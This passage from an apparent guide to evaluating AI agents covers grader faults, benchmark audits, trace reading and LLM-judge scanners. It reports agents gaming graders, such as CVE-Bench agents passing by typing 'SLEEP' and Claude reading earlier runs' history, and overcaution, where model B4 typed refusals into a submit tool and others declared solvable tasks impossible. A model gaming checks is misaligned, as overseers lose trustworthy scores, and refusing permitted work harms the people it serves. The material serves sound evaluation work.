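A grader can be faulty even when a reference solution passes it. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), a study of coding agents that revive old software, reports 28 grader defects, 24 of which rejected correct work. In all but one case, the researchers had first blamed the model. A reference solution can share the grader's assumptions, so it may pass a threshold that nobody could reach by the method the task prescribes. The researchers found such thresholds by solving every case with the prescribed method and recording the resulting error.

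The engineers also need to know whether the graders reject bad work. *Veritas* (2026), which describes a system for generating graders, tests this by removing one block of changes from the reference patch and grading what is left. In 36 of 106 tasks from the coding benchmark DeepSWE, the damaged patch still got full marks. The shop can run the same test on its own reference solution by removing one step at a time.

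People should review the tasks after these automatic checks. *Terminal-Bench-LILT* (2026), a multilingual set of coding tasks, started with the checks that took the least effort, so reviewers saw only the tasks that passed them. About 25% of the reviewed tasks were still unfit for use. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), a customer-service suite, replayed the reference runs and also read all 580 tasks, finding 101 that needed correction.

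### A clean start for every run

Every run should start from the same state, and the agent should not be able to access anything from an earlier run. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an advantage by reading the version history from earlier runs. Runs that share resources can also fail together. If five runs crash because they compete for the same memory, one fault in the environment lowers the success rate as if the agent had failed five times.

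Tasks can also break when something they depend on changes. Zhu and colleagues found that 13 of 46 browser tasks in OSWorld, a test of computer use, no longer worked because websites had changed since its release. This lowered one agent's score on those tasks by 28 percentage points. The shop's sandbox also depends, less obviously, on the date. The kettle arrived six days ago, but if the sandbox uses the real clock, in a month the order will fall outside a 30-day refund period and the correct verdict will reverse. The engineers should keep the sandbox's date and database the same for every run, and rerun the reference solutions regularly.

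Time and memory limits are part of the starting conditions too. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues audited Terminal-Bench 2.0 in *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) and raised limits that were too tight, so that the reference solution and the tests had at least 1.5 times the resources they needed. More than half of the failed runs still ended in a timeout. With the standard limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in OpenAI's own harness than in the benchmark's. Most of that gap disappeared when the researchers multiplied the time limits by 32, so the gap mainly reflected speed.

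### Choosing the graders

| Grader | What it can check | Cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Records, files, tool calls, time and tokens | Engineers' time to write it, then almost nothing per run | Rejects a correct result in a form its author didn't foresee |
| Model | Whether an explanation is clear, complete and in line with the policy | One or more model calls per run | Gives different verdicts on the same text |
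| Person | Anything an expert would notice, including faults nobody listed | Minutes or hours per run | Experts disagree, and tired reviewers miss things |

At three minutes a trace, one person would need 50 hours to grade the shop's 1,000 runs. Anthropic therefore recommends grading with code where possible, using models for what code can't grade, and having people mainly check the code and model graders.

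How reliable a code-based grader is depends on what it reads. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) re-examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had recorded as failures. They judged 15.3% of the verdicts wrong, 10.7% because the grader had rejected a correct result and 4.7% because the task was broken. WebArena, which compares answers, web addresses and page contents with expected values, had rejected correct results in 5 of 23 runs. WorkArena, which checks records in a business database, had no wrong verdicts in 24 runs, although a sample that small is compatible with an error rate of up to about 14%. The study covered only recorded failures, so it doesn't show how often any of these graders passes bad work.

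Model graders also introduce errors. *Veritas* reports that the model judge in MCP-Atlas, a test of tool use, changed its verdict on identical input in 72 of 500 tasks and rejected a correct paraphrase in 47. Anthropic suggests two simple precautions, which are allowing the judge to answer "unknown" and using a separate judge for each question. The section on scanners and language-model judges explains how to measure a judge's error.

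### The graders for one refund task

So far the shop's agent has compared postcodes in the text it writes, where code can't reliably find the comparison. So the engineers give it a tool, `verify_identity`, which takes an order number and a postcode and returns "match" or "no match". The graders for the kettle task, adapted from Anthropic's refund example, could then look like this.

```yaml
task: broken-kettle-4417
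start: database snapshot 12, clock at 10 November 2026
graders:
  - type: database
    refunds for order 4417: exactly one, $38.00, paid
    other orders, refunds and customers: unchanged
    emails: exactly one, to the customer on order 4417
  - type: trace
    before the first issue_refund:
      verify_identity for order 4417 returns "match"
      the postcode appears in an earlier customer message
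  - type: model
    answers: yes, no, unknown
    questions:
      - Does the email confirm a refund of $38?
      - Does it give the reason, as the policy states it?
      - Is it free of promises that the policy lacks?
  - type: limits
    maximum: 20 model calls, 3 minutes, $0.50
success: every grader passes
```

The database check covers the forbidden side effects as well as the refund. Zhu and colleagues likewise recommend checking both the parts of the state that should change and the parts that shouldn't.

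The trace check looks at what `verify_identity` returned, since an agent could call the tool, get "no match" and pay anyway. A grader in CVE-Bench, a test of hacking skills, checked only for an attempt. It searched the log for the command `SLEEP`, which one attack uses to make a database pause. Agents could pass by putting the word anywhere in a query, even if the command never ran, which inflated scores by 32.5 points according to Zhu and colleagues. The trace check needs its second condition because the agent can see the postcode in the order and could pass it to the tool without asking the customer.

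The shop's grader requires the identity check but otherwise lets the agent take any route. A skipped check leaves no record in the database, so a grader that looks only at the outcome can't detect it. Checking even one step goes against some advice. Bercovich would grade only outcomes, except to prevent cheating, and Anthropic also prefers to grade the result.

A model has to grade the email because a text search for "$38" would miss "38 dollars" and accept "we cannot refund your $38". If the model returns "unknown", a person reads the email.

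The engineers can now try the graders on the reference solution and on damaged copies of it.

| Run | Database | Trace | Model | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | Pass | Pass | Pass | Success |
| Idle agent | Fail | Fail | Fail | Failure |
| Refund never confirmed | Fail | Pass | Pass | Failure |
| Postcode copied from the order | Pass | Fail | Pass | Failure |
| Email says the refund was refused | Pass | Pass | Fail | Failure |

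Each of the last three runs fails only one grader. The model judge passes the unconfirmed refund because the email reads well and the judge has no access to the database.

### How faulty tests distort scores

CORE-Bench asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on it and later 95%. Anthropic attributes the rise to corrected grading and tasks and to a less restrictive harness. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, the maintainers' account, reports that changing the harness to Claude Code raised the score from 42% to 78%, and correcting the grading then raised it to 95%.

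The grading fault came from a reasonable method of allowing for variation between runs. The maintainers had run each paper's code three times and accepted any answer within a 95% prediction interval around their results. When all three runs gave the same number, the interval shrank to a point, and the grader rejected 96.12 because it required 96.124991... Some other tasks were ambiguous. The maintainers regraded eight tasks by hand and removed a ninth because its data was no longer online. They had missed these faults when they built the benchmark because the best agents then scored about 20% and rarely got far enough to be rejected unfairly.

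The effect of a harness depends on the model. Claude Opus 4.1 scored almost ten points lower in Claude Code than in the maintainers' harness. In *UniACE*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran several benchmarks in one shared harness and found large score changes in both directions. DeepSeek-V3.2 fell from 81.1% to 45.6% on one retail test, while GPT-3.5-Turbo rose from 20.0% to 55.7% on another. The shop should test its agent in the harness it uses to serve customers.

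Terminal-Bench 2.0 went through human review, model-assisted review and tests for exploits before its release, but Buchanan and colleagues still found that 28 of its 89 tasks needed repair. The pass rates in these examples from their results are averages over all the agents they tested.

| Task | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| `polyglot-c-py` | 5.0% | 80.0% |
| `sam-cell-seg` | 0.0% | 53.3% |
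| `filter-js-from-html` | 0.0% | 6.7% |
| `overfull-hbox` | 53.3% | 36.7% |

The last task became harder because its grader had been accepting wrong answers after a broken setup left it with nothing to compare them against. Agents' overall scores moved by up to 12 points. The ranking of the 19 agents stayed much the same (rank correlation 0.958), but some moved by up to three places. Faulty tasks could therefore lead an operator to pick the wrong one of two similar agents.

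When a task's description and its test disagree, the task author can change either. Bercovich usually finds it simpler to tighten the description. Buchanan and colleagues more often changed the test to accept any correct solution, because stating what the test looks for can give away part of the answer. The choice is easier for the shop, because its tests should match the instructions and policy the agent has in live use. A hint given only in the test would make the agent look better than it is.

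Zhu and colleagues built the Agentic Benchmark Checklist from problems like these. One part covers task validity, meaning that an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the skill being tested. Another covers outcome validity, meaning that a pass from the grader reflects real success. A third covers how the developers report results. Of the ten popular benchmarks they assessed, seven had flaws in task validity, seven in outcome validity and all ten in reporting. Some of the errors inflated scores. KernelBench, which tests code for graphics processors, overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points because it varied the numbers in its test inputs but never the inputs' shape or layout in memory.

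In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, which it had helped to create. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's audit of 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because its model o3 did not solve them consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of those audited. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required specific implementation details. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned, so a working solution that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behavior that the description didn't mention. One description reported a single bug, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three.

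The 59.4% applies only to tasks that were difficult for o3. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, so an agent that failed all of them could score at most about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%. Some models had passed faulty tests using memorized answers, so higher scores had come to depend partly on what a model had seen in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, its reasoning included a parameter, recalled from the software's release notes, that the tests required but the task description omitted.

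OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that one broken task's description called for one space, but its hidden test accepted only two.

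Audits that start from failed runs tend to find tests that are too strict, so OpenAI's first audit was unlikely to find lenient ones. METR found some by having maintainers read patches that had passed. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks, found that lenient tests were the most common fault. In one task, users should have been able to register without an email address, but both tests supplied one. The shop's engineers should therefore read some successful runs as well as failed ones.

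### Signs of a broken task

If no run of a task ever passes, engineers should suspect the task first. According to Anthropic, zero successes in 100 runs by a leading model is most often a sign of a faulty task. Zero in five is much weaker evidence, since an agent that succeeds 20% of the time will fail five runs in a row about a third of the time. A person can settle the question by attempting the task with the agent's tools, as *τ-Emotion-Bench* did for some tasks that every model had failed. A task can also be both broken and hard. Repairs to `filter-js-from-html`, for example, raised its pass rate only from zero to 6.7%.

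Results that don't match the expected difficulty are another sign of a faulty task or grader. Zhu and colleagues advise that if an agent consistently fails easy tasks, those tasks may be impossible, and if it succeeds only on hard ones, the hard ones may have a shortcut (see the section on forbidden routes). Anthropic gives a related example from METR's time-horizon tasks. In some of them, the instructions were to reach a stated score, but agents had to exceed it to pass. Models that followed the instructions failed, while models that ignored the stated goal did better.

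Bercovich also looks closely when several agents give the same wrong answer, or when runs fail somewhere other than the step the author expected to be hard. To check whether a grader is at fault, the engineers can temporarily add hints and name the method to use. If an agent still fails with that much help, the grader probably accepts only its author's solution.

When a trace shows that a grader rejected a valid solution, engineers should correct the grader and use it to regrade every stored run, including the ones that passed. The score may change even though the agent hasn't, so they should record the suite's version number with each result.

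### Capability suites and regression suites

Anthropic distinguishes capability suites from regression suites. A capability suite contains tasks that the agent often fails, and shows whether new versions can do more. A regression suite contains tasks that the agent already handles, so its pass rate should stay close to 100%, and a drop suggests that a change broke something. If the shop combined both suites into one score, the agent could start solving ten difficult refunds and stop solving ten simple ones, and the score would not change.

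Tasks move from the capability suite to the regression suite once the agent passes them reliably. Anthropic sets no threshold for this, but the shop might require the agent to succeed in all five runs for three versions in a row. Passing all 15 runs is still compatible with a true success rate as low as 82%, so the engineers should expect the agent to fail a moved task occasionally. The shop must also still care about the task, because running a regression suite for every new version takes time and money.

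A capability suite is saturated when the agent passes every solvable task. Large improvements start to look small long before that. If the shop's agent passes 95% of runs, a new version that fails half as often gains only 2.5 percentage points. Anthropic reports that the code-review company Qodo was at first unimpressed by Opus 4.5 because Qodo's short coding tests didn't capture the model's gains on longer, more complex work. Qodo then built a new set of tests.

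Broken tasks make up a larger share of failures as the agent improves. If 4% of the shop's tasks are impossible, they account for a tenth of the failures when the agent passes 60% of runs and four fifths when it passes 95%. Engineers who keep adjusting the agent to pass the remaining tasks may end up fitting it to faults in the tasks. They should check the remaining failures by hand, move the solved tasks to the regression suite and write harder ones from new support tickets. CORE-Bench's maintainers had prepared for saturation by keeping a second set of papers private, to open once an agent passed 80%.

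## Reading traces by hand and classifying failures

The graders show which part of the definition a run broke, but not what the agent did wrong. The database check fails whether the agent refunded the wrong order, misread the policy or never confirmed the payment, and each of these needs a different repair. Somebody has to read the traces to tell them apart. The usual procedure has six steps:

1. Choose which traces to read, some at random and some because they look unusual.
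2. Read several from beginning to end, including successes.
3. For each failed run, note the first decisive error and its step number.
4. Group the notes into failure types and define each type in a sentence.
5. Count the types in the random sample.
6. Repair the commonest or most harmful ones, and write tasks that would catch them if they came back.

### Choosing which traces to read

A random sample shows how common a fault is. If the fault affects a share p of runs, the chance that at least one of n randomly chosen traces contains it is

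1 − (1 − p)^n

Engineers who read a sample of 30 traces have a 26% chance (1 − 0.99^30) of seeing a fault that occurs in 1% of runs. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, they need to read about 300 traces, which takes 50 hours at ten minutes each.

A fault that doesn't appear in the sampled traces may still occur in other runs. If none of 30 traces shows a refund to the wrong customer, the true rate could still be almost 10%, because when no fault is found, the upper 95% confidence limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of traces.

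Runs of the same task often fail in the same way, so reading all five can waste time. Suppose the 1% of runs with the fault are all the runs of two tasks. If the engineers read one run of each of the 200 tasks, they are certain to find the fault, and they read 200 traces instead of 300.

Targeted sampling means picking traces that are likely to contain a problem. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) suggests several groups, including these four.

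| Traces to pick | What they may reveal | Example from the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Successes with unusually few steps | A shortcut or a lenient grader | A refund after two model calls, without a look at the policy |
| Runs near a limit | Loops, slow tools or a limit that is too tight | A run that used 19 of its 20 model calls |
| Tasks with mixed results | The step at which good and bad runs part ways | A task the agent passes in three runs of five |
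| Runs with tool errors | Broken tools, or requests the agent gets wrong | A run in which `get_order` timed out |

Dubois and colleagues also advise reading extra traces from rare but important categories, which for the shop might be claims above $100. They recommend reading some traces in full and only the beginning and end of others. Five turns on either side of a particular event may be enough.

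Only the random sample directly gives a rate for all runs. Suppose 48 of the shop's 960 valid runs contain a tool error. The engineers read 20 of these and find that in 12 the agent repeated a failed request without changing it. If they drew the 20 at random from the 48, the 60% rate applies only to runs with a tool error, so they can estimate that about 29 runs, or 3% of the total, have the problem. If they picked the 20 that looked worst, they can't estimate how many runs have the problem. They should therefore keep the random and targeted traces in separate lists.

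Targeted sampling also misses problems that nobody thought to look for. The kettle run failed, but its length was ordinary and all its tool calls returned code 200. It would fall in the table's third group if other runs of the task had succeeded, and otherwise in no group.

### From notes to failure types

A decisive error is a mistake that the agent doesn't recover from and that is enough to make the run fail. Many errors are not decisive. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran agents 21,730 times on nine benchmarks. On two of these, SciCode and CORE-Bench, the agents had at least one failed tool call in almost every run, even when they succeeded.

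People reading a trace note the first decisive error because later ones often follow from it. If the agent opens the wrong order, it will probably also refund the wrong amount and send a misleading email, and counting these as three separate failures would overstate the number of problems.

When a run breaks two requirements for unrelated reasons, each failure needs its own note. In the kettle run, the agent broke the identity rule at step 4, when it requested the refund without asking for a postcode. The refund went missing because of a separate error at step 6, when the agent emailed the customer instead of confirming the payment. A useful note identifies the step and the error, such as "step 6: treated 'confirmation required' as a completed refund". A note such as "the agent was careless" gives an engineer nothing to check or repair.

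In an invented example, an agent that handles refunds fails 200 runs. Code already finds the 60 that gave the right refund but skipped the identity check, so the engineers choose 50 of the other 140 at random to read. For each one, they note the first error that led to the wrong outcome. After a few dozen notes, the same problems start to recur and the engineers can group them.

| Failure type | Traces, of 50 | Estimated runs, of 140 | Possible response |
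|---|---|---|---|
| Refund never confirmed | 19 | 53 | Have the tool return an error until the agent confirms |
| Policy misread | 12 | 34 | Clarify the clause and add tasks that depend on it |
| Handed over a claim it should have paid | 8 | 22 | State the $100 limit in the agent's instructions |
| Wrong order refunded | 4 | 11 | Have the tool reject orders from other customers |
| Other | 7 | 20 | Read more traces |

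The 95% interval for the most common type in the sample runs from about 26% to 52% of these failures, and the interval for the second most common runs from 14% to 37%, so we can't tell from this sample which is more common overall. The harm a failure causes also matters when deciding what to fix first. Kapoor and colleagues point out that web-agent benchmarks give the same score of zero to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks a user's credit card details. The shop may want to start with the four refunds to the wrong order.

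The number of failures in each category also depends on the mix of tasks. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, examined agent-safety tests in which attackers hide harmful instructions in material the agent reads. The instructions had arrived in a response from an online service in 84.9% of the runs where an attack worked, but 84.6% of the classified tasks delivered them that way, so the high share is not evidence of a particular weakness. After adjusting for the type of attack and behavior, they found no clear difference between services and local files. Similarly, a refund is due in 130 of the shop's 200 tasks, so if all tasks were equally hard, about 65% of failures would come from those tasks.

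### What 6,390 traces added to a pass rate

The UK AI Security Institute combined reading traces with counting in its study of hacking exercises. Nine models from two developers, labeled A and B, attempted 71 exercises ten times each, for a total of 6,390 runs. In each exercise, the agent had to find a hidden string, called a flag, and enter it with a submit tool that allowed unlimited guesses. A run ended when the agent found the flag, exceeded the amount of text the model could take in at once, or used 2.5 million tokens.

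The newest model from each developer solved 55% of the exercises at least once in ten attempts, two to four times as many as the models from early 2024. To understand these results, the researchers read failed traces from ten exercises and listed anything that suggested a fault in the test or an agent performing below its ability. They then used code to measure the length of all the traces, the types of message in them and the tools the agents called. For some patterns, they also used keyword searches and a language model.

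The most serious problem involved a model labeled B4. About 30% of its traces were roughly 800 messages long, and 95% of the agent's messages in them were refusals. B4 was typing its refusals into the submit tool, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts. The harness treated each refusal as a wrong guess and prompted B4 to continue. B4 never tried the exercises in almost a third of its runs, so its pass rate couldn't show whether it was able to solve them. The 10% refusal rate and the frequent policy warnings in the Institute's shorter summary come from another model, B5.

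Other agents gave up without refusing. A1, B2 and B3 worked for a while, then declared the exercise impossible or told the user what to do next. Their typical message was nearly 1,000 characters long, compared with 100 or fewer for the other models, and the long messages tended to appear when the agent had stopped using its tools. Two models hardly used their reasoning mode, although the researchers had set it to "high".

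The newest models, A4 and B5, almost never gave up this way, so some of the rise in pass rates may reflect persistence rather than hacking skill. The study doesn't measure how much. The Institute says it is unclear whether the models would have solved more exercises if it had fixed the refusals and tool-use problems.

The findings differ in how far they generalize. The figures for B4 come from counts over all of its traces. The researchers chose the traces they read from failed runs without a sampling rule, so their observations can't be turned into rates. The Institute lists the missing rule among the study's limitations. The language-model search for signs of giving up covered only 20 of the 71 exercises, ten unsolved and ten solved.

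### MAST, a published list of failure types

Engineers can derive failure types from their own notes or start with an existing list. One such list, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) from 2025, has 14 failure types in three categories. It covers systems in which several agents divide up the work. For example, one agent might plan a program, another write it and a third check it. The study behind MAST involved six expert annotators and covered seven such systems and more than 200 tasks.

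| Category | Failure types |
|---|---|
| Specification issues | Disobeying the task's requirements; disobeying the assigned role; repeating steps; losing the conversation history; not knowing when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | Restarting the conversation; not asking for clarification; drifting away from the task; withholding information; ignoring another agent's input; acting against one's own reasoning |
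| Task verification | Stopping too early; checking too little or not at all; checking incorrectly |

The annotators reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. Kappa measures how much two people agree beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two of the shop's engineers each mark 10% of traces as containing a particular fault. If they marked traces at random, they would still agree on 82% of them, mostly because both would leave the same ones unmarked. If they agree on 94%, kappa is (0.94 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.67. A kappa of 0.88 is high, but MAST's annotators reached it while developing the definitions together over repeated rounds. New readers who have only the written list may agree less, so a team that adopts MAST should have two people label the same traces and calculate its own kappa.

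According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, the 14 types come from 150 traces. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), an overview of how agents fail, gives the number of traces covered as more than 1,600. A larger collection helps estimate how common each type is, but it doesn't make the list fit every kind of system. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that work for different people and keep their information private. Three MAST types (losing the conversation history, restarting the conversation and repeating steps) don't arise there because they can occur only when the agents share one process. Other failures in that setting have no counterpart in MAST.

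The shop has only one agent, so most of MAST's middle category doesn't apply, although the agent can still fail to ask the customer for clarification. The kettle run fits at least three types, because the agent disobeyed a requirement, stopped too early and checked too little. An engineer can't tell from "checked too little" which reply the agent misread. So MAST is more useful to the shop as a checklist than as a replacement for its own, narrower types.

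*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* describes two studies of single agents that suggest additional failure categories. Bouzenia and colleagues analyzed 120 traces and found agents that reasoned incoherently, ignored what their tools returned or repeated the same action in a loop. Liu and colleagues studied 10,000 traces and found that a poorly specified plan did more damage than no plan.

### Finding the step to blame

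A reader who notes "step 6" is judging what caused the failure, which is difficult for both people and models. Researchers have mostly tested models, by comparing their answers with human annotators' labels. Who&When, a 2025 dataset of failures from 127 multi-agent systems, has labels for the agent responsible and the decisive step. *TRAIL* (2025) contains 148 traces with 841 labeled errors, and a model has to identify the location and type of each error.

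| Test | What the model must identify | Best result in the paper that introduced the test (2025) | Newer result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | The responsible agent | 53.5% | About 77% |
| Who&When | The decisive step | 14.2% | 29.3% on hand-built systems, 52.0% on generated ones |
| TRAIL, research questions | Location and type of error | 18% | 61.6% |
| TRAIL, programming | Location and type of error | 5% | 63.8% |

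The newer Who&When results come from *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026), whose method first maps how the steps depend on each other. The newer TRAIL results come from *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026), by Madvil, Dym and colleagues at the evaluation company Deepchecks. Their system judges each model call and tool call separately, then looks for patterns across the run. It uses GPT-5.4, which scored only 14.6% and 1.4% when it read each trace in one go, so most of the improvement came from dividing up the trace. But the score measures the share of flagged errors that match a label, so a system could score well and still miss many errors.

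The labels are judgments too, so high agreement with them would not prove a diagnosis correct. Two annotators can reasonably blame different steps of the same run. The labels may also follow a simple pattern. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites a finding by Naagarajan and Streif that always blaming the last step matches the label 67% to 96% of the time on existing test sets.

One way to avoid disputed labels is to create failures with a known cause. *Who&When Pro* replays the beginning of a successful run exactly and then inserts one error, a method that has produced 12,326 failed runs. However, inserted errors may not resemble the ones that agents make on their own.

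An obvious error in a trace may have had no effect on the result. Kapoor and colleagues used a language model to flag problems in 1,634 traces from three benchmarks and compared failed runs with successful ones.

| Benchmark and problem | Flagged in failed runs | Flagged in successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| SciCode, tool errors | 97.7% | 100% |
| CORE-Bench, tool errors | 89.7% | 83.9% |
| CORE-Bench, broken instructions | 62.8% | 28.1% |
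| AssistantBench, obstacles in the environment | 56.4% | 2.3% |

A reader should look at successful runs as well as failed ones. Tool errors appeared in nearly all failed SciCode runs, but they were just as common in successful runs, defined here as those that solved any part of their task. An engineer who read only the failed runs might blame the tool errors for the failures.

A large difference between failures and successes doesn't prove a cause either. On AssistantBench, the model was instructed to flag an environmental obstacle only when a run had ended without a final answer, so a flagged run was almost certain to be a failure. On CORE-Bench, breaking instructions could have caused agents to fail, but difficult tasks might also have led them both to break instructions and to fail.

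### Replaying a run with the error corrected

To show that an error caused a failure, engineers have to correct the error and see whether the result changes. They restore the environment and the conversation to the moment before the error, replace the agent's action with a correct one and let the same agent continue. Because the agent may act differently each time, they repeat this several times. They also need a control, in which they replay the agent's original action from the same point. Without the control, they can't tell whether the correction helped or the agent would have succeeded on another try.

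Canale and Soulis tested whether models could correct 62 failed runs from a simulated online shop, where agents issue refunds, handle recalls and record damaged stock. They gave each failed trace to a model, which proposed one replacement action. The original agent then continued five times from the replacement and five times from its own action, and the score was the success rate with the replacement minus the rate without it. Corrections from the highest-scoring model, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points (95% interval 40 to 63). The control was important because agents succeeded 27.7% of the time when the researchers replayed an unchanged action from a randomly chosen step.

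In one of the 62 runs, the agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries and failed because its email was incomplete. Nine models proposed a better email at step 43, and the agent then succeeded in four or five of five attempts, compared with one of five for the control. Two others had the agent look up an order at step 34, which led to three successes, compared with none for the control. Both corrections helped, so the experiment doesn't identify a single step as the cause. Another model changed a refund amount at step 42. The agent then failed all five times, although it had succeeded in three of five attempts with its original action.

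Replay requires an accurate copy of the original conditions. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes fail at random, and continued from each using fixed rules instead of a model. Five copies of each state always behaved the same as one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when 5% of tool calls failed, and in 20 when 20% did. The saved states didn't include the current position in the sequence of random numbers, and once the researchers saved that too, every copy matched the original. The final grades had been the same throughout, so comparing only grades would have missed the problem. Before correcting anything, engineers should replay a run unchanged and compare its tool results with the original trace.

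*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes a variant in which the agent chooses again at the suspected step, so nobody has to write a correct action. The method then measures how the results change. Its developers have validated it only on artificial examples with known causes.

Kapoor and colleagues did not replay their failed runs. They explain that they would have had to save the state of the agent and environment at each point of failure, correct the error and continue from there, which was beyond their computing budget. The project was already so expensive that most agents ran only once per benchmark. Without replays, they can't tell whether fixing a flagged problem would have led to success or only exposed the next error.

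The shop can afford the test for a few important failures, since at 24 cents a run, five continuations with a correction and five without cost at most $2.40. For the kettle run, the engineers would restore the state after step 5 and replace the email with a confirmation of the refund. The money would reach the customer, but the run would still fail because the agent never asked for the postcode. If they corrected only step 4, the agent might ask for the postcode and then overlook the confirmation again. No single correction is sure to make this run succeed, so the engineers should check the result for each requirement and also try both corrections together.

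For a common failure type, it may be simpler to fix the problem and rerun the whole test. Pakhomov and Nijkamp report that MAST's developers tried this with two design changes, which improved results by 9.4% and 15.6%. This shows whether the fix helps overall, even if the notes identify the wrong step as the cause. The engineers should then read a new random sample of traces, because an agent that now confirms its refunds may get further into a task and then fail for another reason.

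## Reading traces with scanners and language-model judges

An engineer can read about 50 traces in a working day, but a busy support agent can produce that many in an hour, so software has to go through the rest. A scanner automatically searches traces for a named pattern, using either string matching or a language model. An LLM judge is a language model used as a grader. Both make mistakes, so engineers have to measure their error rates before relying on their counts.

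### From a keyword search to a model scanner

Dubois and colleagues divide the work into seven steps and illustrate each with the same example, a scanner that detects when agents refuse to do their task.

| Step | Refusal example |
|---|---|
| 1. Define the purpose | Check whether anything other than skill affects scores on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises |
| 2. Prepare the traces | Collect runs by several models in one database and remove incomplete ones |
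| 3. Explore them | Read low-scoring runs, notice that some agents decline steps as "too dangerous", and try a keyword search |
| 4. Refine the question | Ask whether refusals explain the failures, and list the signs of a refusal |
| 5. Build the scanner | Have a language model sort each run into one of four categories |
| 6. Validate it | Compare its labels with a researcher's on 400 traces |
| 7. Use the results | Count refusals for each model, and perhaps rerun the tasks that agents refused |

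The keyword search looked for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" in the agents' messages. It found a few refusals but missed others, because models word their refusals in many ways. The model scanner that replaced it sorts traces into four categories: no refusal, partial refusal (the agent objects but then makes real progress), indirect refusal (it avoids the task without openly refusing) and critical refusal (it never attempts the task). The scanner reads the whole trace, since an agent that refuses at first may comply later. In early trials, the scanning model sometimes continued the hacking exercise instead of grading it, so the researchers clarified its job in the prompt.

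On the labeled traces, the scanner's F1 score for detecting any refusal was 0.998. F1 combines the share of flags that are right (precision) with the share of real cases that the scanner finds (recall). The scanner also chose the right one of the four categories 99.0% of the time. Dubois and colleagues name both GPT-5 and Sonnet 4 as the scanning model, so it is unclear which produced these scores. The question was also fairly easy, and one researcher supplied all the labels.

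While reviewing the results, the researchers noticed agents that gave up by declaring an exercise unsolvable, and they widened "indirect refusal" to include this. So a scanner can match human labels almost perfectly even when the definition behind both leaves out something important. After a change like this, engineers need freshly labeled traces, because they have already adjusted the scanner to the old ones.

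UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* presents a free program that runs scanners over thousands of traces in parallel. Docent, from Transluce, searches run metadata, uses a model to read individual traces, and cites the runs behind each claim.

### Writing the rubric

The shop's engineers might want to find every run like the kettle run, in which the agent announced a refund that never happened. The following invented scanner uses a language model to look for such runs.

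```yaml
scanner: unconfirmed-refund
reads: issue_refund calls, their results, all later messages to the customer
question: Did the agent report a refund that the tool had not confirmed?
labels:
  supported: agent reports a refund; a result contains its refund number
  unsupported: agent reports a refund; no result contains a refund number
  no claim: agent reports no refund
  other: none of these fits; explain why
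examples:
  unsupported: result "confirmation required", then "Refund issued."
  not unsupported: result "confirmation required", then "I still need to confirm this."
output: quoted lines with step numbers, then the reason, then one label
```

The two examples have the same tool result and differ only in what the agent told the customer, so they show the model where the boundary between the labels lies. The scanner has to quote lines because, according to Dubois and colleagues, models sometimes report content that isn't in the trace, and an engineer can look up a quoted line in seconds. The reason comes before the label so that the model works through the evidence first. Reading the reason also often reveals a confusing instruction. The rubric should contain everything that defines the labels, so that the people who later check the scanner work from the same text.

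The "other" label catches problems that nobody expected. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, describe a judge that lacked this label. It graded an agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand, and it could score only intent, brand voice and personalization. In 220 test conversations, the judge wrote 114 notes about faults in the shopping cart or order confirmation. It scored 113 of them as brand-voice problems, the loosest of the three categories.

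None of the notes stopped a release, because the automatic gate responded only to crashes, missing replies and a few fixed checks, and did not use the judge's scores. In one batch of 100 conversations, the gate flagged nothing and human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. The "one in five" in the title is roughly the share of human-found problems that the gate caught. It therefore reflects the rubric and the lack of a connection between the judge's scores and the gate more than the judge's ability to spot faults.

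Long traces need splitting or filtering because models tend to overlook material in the middle of a long text. But splitting can separate two pieces of evidence that matter only together. If the kettle trace were split between steps 5 and 6, neither part would show that the agent's message contradicted the tool's reply. In one of Zhang and colleagues' scenarios, a customer mentions a dairy allergy and confirms the order in the same message. A judge that reads only the agent's last reply has no evidence that the cart already contains dairy products. The shop's scanner therefore drops irrelevant messages but keeps each refund result together with everything the agent told the customer afterwards.

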